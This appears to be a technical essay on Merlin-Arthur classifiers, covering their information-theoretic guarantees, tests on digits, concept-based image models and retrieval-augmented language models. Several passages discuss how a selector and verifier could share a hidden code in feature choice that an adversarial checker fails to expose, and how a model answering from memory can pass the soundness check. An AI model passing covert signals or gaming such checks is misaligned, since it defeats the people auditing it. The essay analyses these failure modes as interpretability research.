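The guarantee is a lower bound, so Merlin's features may be much more informative than the figure an auditor calculates. A result of 0.1 bits could mean that the features are poor or that the bound is loose. The bound is close to the true value on the fish and fruit dataset, but few datasets are arranged so unfavourably. On ordinary data, several steps of the proof lose precision, and the conversion into bits magnifies each loss.

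### Where the guarantee shrinks

The bound subtracts the completeness error in full because the proof assigns a precision of 0 to the features that fail to convince Arthur, although their precision is usually higher. Training against Morgana makes Arthur cautious, so he may answer "don't know" even to a feature that occurs in only one class. With balanced classes, even a selector that shows the same random positions regardless of the image has an average precision of at least 0.5. The table shows how much assigning a precision of 0 loosens the bound when κ/α is 1 and the classes are balanced. Its last column assumes that the features on which Arthur fails are as precise as the others.

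| Each error | Guaranteed precision | Guaranteed information | Information without the subtraction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.86 bits | 0.92 bits |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.53 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.28 bits | 0.53 bits |

The third column also shows that entropy rises steeply near certainty. The first percentage point of error removes 0.14 bits. Each further point removes about 0.08 bits between 1 and 5 per cent, and about 0.05 between 5 and 10 per cent. Parcalabescu explains in the blog post on language models that a system that is wrong once in twenty loses 0.29 of its one bit, because rare errors are hard to predict. The loss is greater when the two errors are added. If both are 5 per cent, they count as a single error of 10 per cent, which removes 0.47 bits.

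A feature with a precision of 0.98 leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so the slope is not a fault in the bound. But it turns a small gap in precision into a large gap in information. If Merlin's features are perfect and the bound gives 0.98, it understates the precision by 2 points and the information by 14 per cent.

Converting average precision to bits itself loosens the bound when some features are more precise than others. If 96 per cent of inputs get a feature with a precision of 1 and the rest get one with a precision of 0.5, the formula allows for 0.14 bits of remaining uncertainty, but the true average is 0.04 bits.

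The bound is also loose because it takes each error rate from the class where that rate is higher. Suppose Arthur fails on 2 per cent of Merlin's features in class A but on 40 per cent in class B, while Morgana fools him on 2 per cent of inputs in both. The bound uses the 40 per cent for both classes and guarantees a precision of 0.57, or 0.01 bits. An auditor could easily tighten this by calculating a bound for each class and averaging the two, since the proof treats the classes separately until its last step. The guaranteed precision would then be 0.76, or 0.21 bits.

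The constant κ makes the bound more cautious even when κ is only 1, because for each input the proof uses the worst of Merlin's successful features that the input contains, regardless of which one he sent. Suppose every boat image shows a mast and a sail. No island image contains the mast, but 5 per cent of them contain the sail. Merlin shows the mast for 99 boats in 100 and the sail for the rest, and Arthur accepts both. The average precision for boats is then 0.9995, but the proof uses the sail for every boat, which gives 0.95. If Arthur learned to decline the sail, the guarantee for boats would rise to 0.99, even though Merlin would be sending the same features.

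All of these steps can only make the guarantee too low, whereas a wrong assumption about κ and α can also make it too high. With errors of 1 per cent, an auditor who assumes κ/α is 1 when it is 6 claims 0.22 bits more than the theorem guarantees.

### The test on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues checked the bound against measured precision on MNIST. They trained Arthur, a small convolutional network, to tell a 2 from a 4, and separately a 6 from a 9, and varied the number of pixels that Merlin and Morgana could show. They tried four versions of the selectors: optimisers for both, U-Nets for both, a U-Net for Merlin with an optimiser for Morgana, and one U-Net per digit that served as both.

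After 12 rounds of training, the researchers measured completeness and soundness and calculated the bound, treating κ and α as constants of order one. To estimate the true precision, they searched MNIST for images that shared the features Merlin had selected. In this search they found the 13 fours that share one feature and the 16 twos that share another. For the pair 6 and 9, they repeated the training ten times to see how much the results varied.

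The calculated bound never exceeded the measured precision. It was close for large masks but fell sharply when Merlin could show only a few pixels. One reason was that Arthur tended to stop recognising one of the two digits, and the bound depends only on the worse class. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest adding a term to Arthur's training that keeps completeness equal across classes. Results for small masks also varied more between runs. No strategy is perfect with so few pixels, and the players alternated between better completeness and better soundness.

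The bound was tightest when Merlin and Morgana used the same method. It was loose when a network played Merlin and an optimiser played Morgana, because the network had to generalise from its training images, while the optimiser could search each test image directly. This advantage can raise Morgana's α above 1, but that explains only a small part of the looseness. Suppose Merlin convinces Arthur on 80 per cent of images, every image contains one of his successful features, and Morgana finds such a feature whenever one is present. Then α is 1.25. With a soundness error of 5 per cent and κ = 1, using this α instead of 1 raises the guaranteed precision only from 0.74 to 0.75. Merlin's own failures lower the guarantee more, because each counts as a feature with a precision of 0. Morgana may also fool Arthur with features that Merlin never uses, which raises the soundness error without making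 Merlin's features less precise.

Wäldchen and colleagues offer this as their evidence that the constants are of order one. The test would have counted against this if Merlin and Arthur had settled on a code that Morgana rarely exposed. Both error rates would then have been low and the calculated bound high, while the measured precision would have been near 0.5. This didn't happen in any of the reported settings.

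However, the result doesn't put an upper limit on κ/α. A larger value would lower the bound, so the measured precision would still lie above it. Merlin also has little need for a code here, since a few well-chosen pixels are often enough to identify the digit.

The test was also least sensitive with small masks, where a code would have helped Merlin most because good features are scarce. The bound there is so low that almost nothing could violate it. For example, a completeness error of 40 per cent and a soundness error of 5 per cent give a bound of 0.52 when κ/α is 1. Completely uninformative features have an average precision of 0.5, so a Merlin that relied entirely on a code would fall only just below the bound. With both errors at 5 per cent, the bound is 0.90, and the same Merlin would violate it by a wide margin.

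Large masks have a different problem, since fewer images share a larger feature. If the original image counts as one of the matches, a feature that no other image shares gets a measured precision of 1, whatever its true precision. Close agreement at the largest mask sizes is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison is most convincing for medium-sized masks, where the error rates are already low and most features still have several matches. Wäldchen and colleagues say that researchers need to repeat the test more extensively on other datasets, but the matching method only works on data simple enough for features to recur.

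### A tighter bound on a different quantity

The variational bound, which uses the average loss of a predictor that sees only the selected features, avoids most of these losses. It has no unknown constants, it doesn't depend only on the worse class, and it is exact if the predictor's probabilities are correct. Suppose a predictor is right on 95 per cent of the selected features and always assigns its answer a probability of 0.95. With two balanced classes, the variational bound is 0.71 bits. A Merlin-Arthur classifier with both errors at 5 per cent guarantees 0.53 bits, and only if κ/α is at most 1.

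The 0.71 bits, though, include whatever the selector signals by choosing one feature over another, while the 0.53 bits cover only the features themselves. The difference is largest in the example of the two black pixels, where the variational bound is 1 bit although the features carry no information. Morgana fools Arthur on every image in that example, so the soundness error is 1. With κ/α = 1, the Merlin-Arthur bound gives a precision of 0.5 and guarantees 0 bits, which is the amount the features carry.

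A tighter variational bound can't replace a loose Merlin-Arthur bound, because improving the predictor brings the variational bound closer to the information in the whole selection. If the selector uses a code, this moves the bound further from the information in the features.

### How much information a sample can certify

Both bounds depend on a finite test set, and there is a general limit on what a finite sample can prove about mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that takes N sample pairs and returns a lower bound on the information between the two members of a pair. They require the method to be *distribution-free*, meaning that its answer must be correct with probability at least 0.99 whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that for 50 or more samples, with probability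 at least 0.96, the method returns at most

2 ln N + 5 nats, or about 2 log₂ N + 7.2 bits.

(A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals 1.44 bits.) With 10,000 samples, the limit is 34 bits, and each doubling of the sample adds only 2 bits.

Suppose a factory prints a random 64-bit number on each product and the same number on its box, so that the product and the box share 64 bits of information. An inspector who looks at 10,000 products will almost certainly see 10,000 different numbers. But if the factory used only ten billion of the possible numbers, chosen at random, more than 99 per cent of such samples would still contain no repeats, and the product and the box would share only 33 bits. A method that must be right about the second factory can't report more than 33 bits there. Because it can't tell the two factories apart from such a sample, it can't report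 more than 33 bits for the first factory either, although the true figure is 64.

The general proof follows the same plan. Starting from any distribution, it keeps the most common values and replaces the rare ones with a limited number of equally likely values. The new distribution has at most a fixed multiple of N² values, so its entropy is at most about 2 ln N plus a constant. In a sample of N, the rare values almost never repeat under either distribution, so the pattern of repeats looks the same. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so the limit on entropy also applies to mutual information.

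This limit hardly matters for a class label. A label carries at most 1 bit with two classes and at most 10 with a thousand, while the limit is already above 18 bits for 50 samples. With two classes, completeness and soundness errors measured on a few thousand test inputs can therefore certify most of the 1 bit without contradicting the theorem.

Experiments confirm that sample size is not the main obstacle for labels. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) paired images by class label, so they knew the true mutual information, which ranged from 0 to 3.3 bits. When they first compressed CIFAR-10 photographs to 16 numbers each, three variational estimators came within about 0.04 bits of the true value. On uncompressed MNIST images, two of the same estimators missed the highest value by 0.6 and 2.0 bits. The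 labels held no more information than before, but the networks had to learn to extract it from raw pixels.

Foresti and colleagues found that every method's estimates eventually levelled off at higher values of mutual information, even for simple distributions. Their simplest explanation uses a line divided into n equal parts. A random point on the line and the part that contains it share log₂ n bits of information, but it takes at least n samples to see every part. A method that makes no assumptions about the distribution therefore needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the information.

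This limit matters for targets such as sentences or whole documents. McAllester and Stratos estimated that two related news articles share about 120 bits and that an English sentence and its German translation share about 55. They trained their models on 68,348 pairs of articles and 160,239 pairs of sentences. With samples of those sizes, no distribution-free method could guarantee more than 39 bits for the articles or 42 bits for the sentences. A distribution-free method would need at least about 10¹⁷ pairs to guarantee 120 bits.

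Mutual information is the entropy of the target minus its entropy once the other member of the pair is known, so guaranteeing a minimum requires a lower limit on the first term and an upper limit on the second. The lower limit is the difficult one. The average loss of any predictor provides an upper limit, and if the predictor gives every outcome a probability of at least 1 per cent, 10,000 samples are enough to estimate that loss to within 0.09 bits with 95 per cent confidence. For two balanced classes, the first term is known to be 1 bit, which is why the variational bound works so well there. For text, a lower limit on entropy would amount to a proof that no future model could predict the text with an average loss below that limit. McAllester and Stratos don't find it surprising that a sample can't provide such a proof.

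Their own estimates of 120 and 55 bits subtract the loss of one model from the loss of another. Each loss is an upper limit on an entropy, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the information. The difference can still be accurate. For randomly shuffled pairs, which should share almost no information, the method gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits.

A guarantee above the limit has to rest on an assumption about the data or apply to a different quantity. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) assumes certain properties of the probability densities and derives error bounds for finite samples, but the error shrinks more slowly as the number of dimensions grows, so the bounds are probably loose for images. V-information is a different quantity, which counts only the information that a chosen family of predictors can use. *A Theory of Usable Information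 Under Computational Constraints* proves that the error of estimating it from a sample is at most the sum of two terms, one that depends on the flexibility of the family and one that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. V-information measures how much the feature helps those predictors, which can be more or less than the mutual information when the target is complicated.

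Merlin-Arthur methods have so far stayed below the limit by using yes-or-no questions. *Neural Concept Verifier* applies the bound to one class at a time, so each guarantee certifies at most 1 bit, or at most 0.47 bits when there are ten equally common classes. Deiseroth and colleagues reduce a free-form answer to whether it is correct, so their guarantee also certifies at most 1 bit. A long answer could contain dozens of bits from the document, but such a guarantee can't measure how many.

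## Whether the guarantee carries over to image concepts and language models

Wäldchen and colleagues tested their bound on handwritten digits, where many images share the same few pixels. Two later projects apply the game to photographs and to documents. In both, the trained Arthur usually resists Morgana, but exactly the same feature hardly ever appears in more than one photograph or document, which changes what the guarantee means.

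### Choosing concepts instead of pixels

*Neural Concept Verifier* describes a system that first translates an image into a list of numbers, one for each *concept*. For photographs, the concepts are the 10,000 most frequent one- and two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions. CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text, scores how well each phrase fits the image. For CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes of objects such as cubes and spheres, a different network finds the objects and describes their properties in 64 entries. Both networks stay fixed while the players train.

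Merlin and Morgana each pick 32 entries for a photograph or 12 for a CLEVR-Hans scene, and Arthur sees only those. The researchers compared this system with an ordinary image network and with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that selects pixels. Completeness here is the share of all images that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's selection, so it can be compared with the ordinary network's accuracy.

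| Dataset (classes) | Accuracy of ordinary network | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR-Hans3 (3) | 97.9% | 96.6% / 99.99% | 98.9% / 100% |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (7) | 98.7% | 97.6% / 99.9% | 97.9% / 100% |
| COCOLogic (10) | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |

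COCOLogic is a set of real photographs whose classes are defined by logical rules about the objects in them. On all three photograph collections, using concepts led to far more correct answers than using pixels. Training was also much faster with concepts, taking about 20 minutes on CIFAR-100 compared with 1.3 days with pixels.

Much of this advantage probably comes from CLIP. A network that saw all 10,000 CLIP scores reached 86.0 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, so the scores were already enough to classify most images before Merlin selected any of them. The comparison also favours concepts because CLIP calculates every score from the whole image. On CIFAR-100, the pixel version of Merlin could show only 32 of 1,024 pixels, while the concept version showed 32 scores that each summarised the whole image.

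Selection alone lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points on CIFAR-100, 6 on COCOLogic and 10 on ImageNet, measured by comparing Arthur with a network given all the scores. Arthur still classified 56 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly with only four concepts per image.

Some of Merlin's selections are easy to understand. For images of cowboy hats, it most often chose "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, the top five included "candle" and "advent", but also "yen" and "cover". The researchers chose these classes as illustrations and note that explanation quality varies across ImageNet. They also left class names in the vocabulary, so "candle" can be part of the explanation for the class "candle".

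When Arthur trained only on Merlin's selections, Morgana fooled him on 62 per cent of CIFAR-100 images and 90 per cent of ImageNet images. Giving her even a small weight in training brought soundness close to the figures in the table, with almost no loss of completeness. But Morgana is a network here, and the researchers acknowledge that their soundness figures measure resistance only to this particular adversary. A separate search for misleading concepts in each image would be a harder test.

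### What the class-by-class bound would guarantee

The researchers did not calculate their class-by-class bound for any dataset, and they call the theory a "theoretical lens". The published error rates show that the bound would guarantee no information for the largest datasets. With 100 equally common classes, the formula guarantees information only if a feature's average precision is above 0.99. The bound can never exceed the completeness for the class, which averages 0.83 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the threshold is 0.999 and completeness averages 0.67.

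CLEVR-Hans3 is more promising. If its three classes are equally common, the errors are spread evenly, and the soundness error is exactly zero, the bound gives a precision of 0.989 for each class, which guarantees 0.83 of the 0.92 bits available. But a test set can't show that an error is exactly zero, and κ could be very large because there are more than 3 × 10¹² ways to choose 12 entries out of 64.

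The class-by-class bound also needs a different Morgana from the one in these experiments, who tries to make Arthur name any wrong class and sends only one selection per image. Suppose a photograph contains one set of concepts that would make Arthur answer "candle" and another that would make him answer "crate". If Morgana sends the second set, the experiment misses the first and underestimates the soundness error for "candle". An auditor would need a separate Morgana for each class, or would have to allow for a smaller α.

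For photographs, the definition of a feature causes a more basic problem. Another image contains Merlin's feature only if it has exactly the same scores for the same concepts. CLIP's scores are continuous numbers, so two photographs almost never agree on 32 of them. In any finite collection, nearly every feature therefore appears in only one image and has a precision of 1, even if Merlin picks the concepts at random. A guarantee of high precision would be true but uninformative about the concepts. Rounding the scores so that they recur would help, provided that Arthur also sees only the rounded scores.

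CLEVR-Hans is the natural dataset for checking the bound, because its concepts are discrete enough to recur. The researchers say precision could be estimated on this kind of data, but they didn't estimate it.

Even a useful guarantee would apply to the list of concepts, not to parts of the image. CLIP's score for "ship" may be high partly because of the water. An explanation consisting of this score would then hide the reliance on water, because nobody has checked how CLIP computed the score.

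A related experiment tested whether the game discourages Arthur from relying on accidental correlations in the training data. In one version of CLEVR-Hans, a property such as the colour grey goes with a particular class during training but not in the test. When every training image had this correlation, Arthur scored 94.2 per cent on the three-class test, and a comparable network without the game scored 95.0. When 105 of the training images (1 per cent) lacked the correlation, Arthur scored 97.1 per cent and the other network 94.8. This fits the theory, because Morgana can expose a misleading property only if some training images contradict it.

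### Hiding sentences from a language model

Deiseroth and colleagues apply the game to *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches for documents relevant to a question and a language model answers the question with those documents in its input. A correct answer doesn't show that the model used the documents, because it may have memorized the answer during training or guessed it from the wording of the question.

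Arthur is the language model here, and Merlin and Morgana decide which sentences of the document he can use. They hide sentences inside the model instead of deleting them from the text. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gathers information from earlier ones through *attention*, which gives token j the weight

exp(sⱼ + mⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ + mₖ),

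where sⱼ measures how relevant token j is. Normally m is zero for all earlier tokens. To hide a token, the researchers set its m to minus infinity, which makes its weight zero. The remaining tokens keep their places, and no marker stands where the hidden text was. Arthur could still notice gaps in the positions, so this method doesn't rule out a code in the choice of sentences.

AtMan, an explanation method by some of the same researchers, ranks the sentences. It hides one sentence at a time and records the probabilities that Arthur gives to the right answer and to "Reject", which means "don't know". This takes only one call to the model per sentence. Merlin then hides the sentences whose individual removal leaves the right answer most probable, and Morgana hides those whose removal makes any other answer most probable. In the main experiments, each hides 60 per cent of the document.

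Arthur trains on the full document and on both shortened versions, with the loss

L = ¼ L_full + ½ L_Merlin + ¼ L_Morgana.

The first two terms are the negative logarithm of the probability that Arthur gives to the right answer. The third is

L_Morgana = −½ log P(right answer) − ½ log P("Reject").

The researchers include the right answer because Morgana's version of the document may still contain the evidence. Training Arthur only to reject that version would teach him to decline whenever a document has gaps.

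The loss for images, −log(A₀ + A_c), is zero whenever Arthur divides all his probability between "don't know" and the right class. The new loss is lowest, at 1 bit, when each gets exactly one half. It therefore also rewards Arthur for giving some probability to the right answer when the evidence is gone, which he can do only from memory or by guessing.

### From free text to a fraction of one bit

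The theorem covers only two classes, but a language model can produce many answers. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore treat the expected answer as one class and all other answers as the second. They require an exact match, so a correct paraphrase counts as wrong.

Arthur's mistakes on the full document create another difficulty. If he often fails even with all the evidence, completeness is low and the bound gives nothing, however well Merlin chooses. The researchers first tried to correct for this with the *explained information fraction*. With C as Arthur's accuracy on the full document, it is

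(1 − Hb(guaranteed precision)) / (1 − Hb(C)).

If completeness and soundness are both 90 per cent, the guaranteed information is 0.28 bits. The fraction is then 0.52 if accuracy is 90 per cent, but 2.3 if accuracy is 70 per cent, which makes no sense because a share can't exceed 1.

For their main results, they measure the error rates only on questions that Arthur answers correctly with the full document. They call this *conditional evaluation*. The denominator is then 1, and the fraction is

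1 − Hb( εc + εs / (1 − εc + εs) ).

The experiments used two Llama models from Meta, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and a Qwen model from Alibaba with 4 billion, on three question sets. Every HotpotQA question has an answer, and finding it requires combining several pieces of evidence. SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA also contain questions that the document doesn't answer. The table compares the models before training, after ordinary fine-tuning on the full documents, and after the game. All the soundness figures come from conditional evaluation.

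| Dataset | Model | Soundness before | After fine-tuning | After the game | Fraction after the game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 1B | 89% | 84% | 96% | 0.62 |
| | Llama 3B | 83% | 78% | 97% | 0.59 |
| | Qwen 4B | 92% | 84% | 98% | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | Llama 1B | 35% | 26% | 90% | 0.31 |
| | Llama 3B | 51% | 28% | 92% | 0.35 |
| | Qwen 4B | 39% | 24% | 92% | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | Llama 1B | 95% | 91% | 91% | 0.29 |
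| | Llama 3B | 62% | 95% | 93% | 0.61 |
| | Qwen 4B | 91% | 92% | 85% | 0.55 |

The largest gains were on HotpotQA. Ordinary fine-tuning on this dataset teaches a model to always answer, and it lowered soundness for all three models even though they were instructed to reject unsupported questions. After the game, soundness was at least 90 per cent. Completeness stayed between 90 and 100 per cent in all nine cases, and accuracy on the full documents was within 3 percentage points of that after ordinary fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, soundness rose for one model and fell for the other two.

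### Scores that don't match the error rates

The published fractions do not follow from the published error rates. Before training, Llama 1B had a completeness of 98 per cent and a soundness of 89 per cent on SQuAD. The formula gives about 0.47 for these values, but the paper reports 0. The discrepancy matters most on TriviaQA, where it changes the conclusion.

| Model on TriviaQA | Published fraction: before / fine-tuned / game | Calculated from the published rates |
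| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 0 / 0.03 / 0.29 | 0.68 / 0.55 / 0.55 |
| Llama 3B | 0 / 0.25 / 0.61 | 0.12 / 0.64 / 0.65 |
| Qwen 4B | 0 / 0.17 / 0.55 | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.44 |

Rounding can't explain differences of this size. For Llama 1B, the error rates after fine-tuning and after the game are the same to the nearest per cent, yet one fraction is almost ten times the other. The researchers don't explain the differences in the appendix. They may have calculated the fractions from the worse class and published average rates, which would make the fractions lower. They may also have averaged the fractions over many batches of questions, which would make them higher because the formula is convex.

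By the published rates, the game clearly helps on HotpotQA, where the fraction rises from almost 0 to between 0.28 and 0.42. It also helps on SQuAD, where the models start higher, between 0.35 and 0.51. On TriviaQA, it does not consistently improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

### Memory and the missing second class

Even a correctly calculated fraction would not show that the answers came from the documents. In the January 2026 version of the paper, a correct answer on Morgana's version counts as sound. A model that had memorised every answer would therefore make no errors with either Merlin or Morgana. Its fraction would be 1, even though the documents had no influence on its answers. Conditional evaluation doesn't help, because it keeps every question that such a model answers from memory.

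Some separate evidence suggests that the game reduces the use of memory. When the researchers hid nearly all of a document from the original models, the probability of the right answer rose again, which they attribute to the models falling back on what they remembered. This rise disappeared after the game.

The theorem also assumes that inputs from two classes can share a feature, so that Morgana can find a feature in one class that Merlin uses for the other. Here the question is part of every input, and each question normally comes with one expected answer. The question alone then determines the answer within the dataset, so any selection of sentences has a precision of 1. As with CLIP's scores, high precision doesn't show that the selected part matters.

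There also isn't 1 bit to explain, since that would require two equally likely outcomes. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest sampling the test questions to make the outcomes equally likely. But if the two outcomes are "right" and "wrong", conditional evaluation keeps only the questions answered correctly on the full document, so the outcome is certain and its entropy is 0.

A better test would pair each question with documents that support different answers. For example, a buyer reports a defect after 15 working days, and the question is whether the report was in time. One contract allows 10 working days and another allows 20. If the test uses equal numbers of both contracts, neither the question alone nor memory helps predict the answer, and the correct answer carries 1 bit of information.

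Deiseroth and colleagues also assume that κ is about 1, because they expect strongly lopsided data to be rare among retrieved documents, and that α is about 1, because they consider Morgana at least as powerful as Merlin. They measure neither. Their ranking can fail when a document states the answer twice. Hiding either sentence alone changes little, so Morgana may leave both in place. Arthur then answers correctly, and they count this as a success for soundness.

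### The company's later results

In a later blog post for Aleph Alpha, the company that developed AtMan, Parcalabescu uses the stricter definition of soundness, which counts even a right answer on Morgana's version as a failure, so the model is no longer rewarded for answering from memory.

The stricter definition also supports a simpler guarantee than the one the researchers use. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Arthur gets Merlin's or Morgana's version. If he usually answers the first and rejects the second, his response reveals the result of the coin toss. By Fano's inequality, it carries at least

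1 − Hb( (εc + εs)/2 )

bits about the toss, provided that the average error is at most one half. With errors of 10 per cent, this is 0.53 bits, and the argument needs neither κ nor α. It proves that Arthur's response depends on which sentences he can see. But it doesn't prove that those sentences support the answer, because an Arthur who had learned to recognise Morgana's pattern of gaps would do just as well.

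A weak Merlin makes Aleph Alpha's score more conservative by raising the completeness error, but a weak Morgana can make the score too high. This contradicts the company's claim that imperfect selectors only make the score more conservative. The company also refers readers to the paper for a comparison of AtMan with an exhaustive search, but the January 2026 version doesn't contain the measurements.

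The newer experiments cover four models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and five collections of questions. The company reports scores between 0.55 and 0.6 in five of six settings. The rate of wrong answers on documents with insufficient evidence was 18 to 20 percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on the full documents was the same.

Aleph Alpha also tested a 30-billion-parameter model on German environmental and administrative law. It had trained the model with the game on very different data, using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of showing the model the right ones. The test had 100 questions about the approval of a hydrogen pipeline, each asking whether the facts in the file met a legal condition. For 22 of them, the file didn't settle the matter.

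| Model | Unanswerable questions recognised, out of 22 |
| --- | --- |
| Aleph Alpha's model, with the game | 20 |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 each |
| Aleph Alpha's model, without the game | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 |

Each model answered every question once, and all the questions came from the same approval procedure. A lead of four questions over the best competitors could easily be due to chance. The nine-question difference between the two versions of the company's own model is more convincing. These results concern the model's willingness to decline, and the company gives no information score for them.

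The company's model gave five wrong verdicts in total and Claude Opus 4.8 gave 15, so Opus had at most 85 right answers. Opus was the most accurate system overall, so the company's model can't have had more than 85 either. It must therefore have declined at least ten of the 78 questions that the file did answer.
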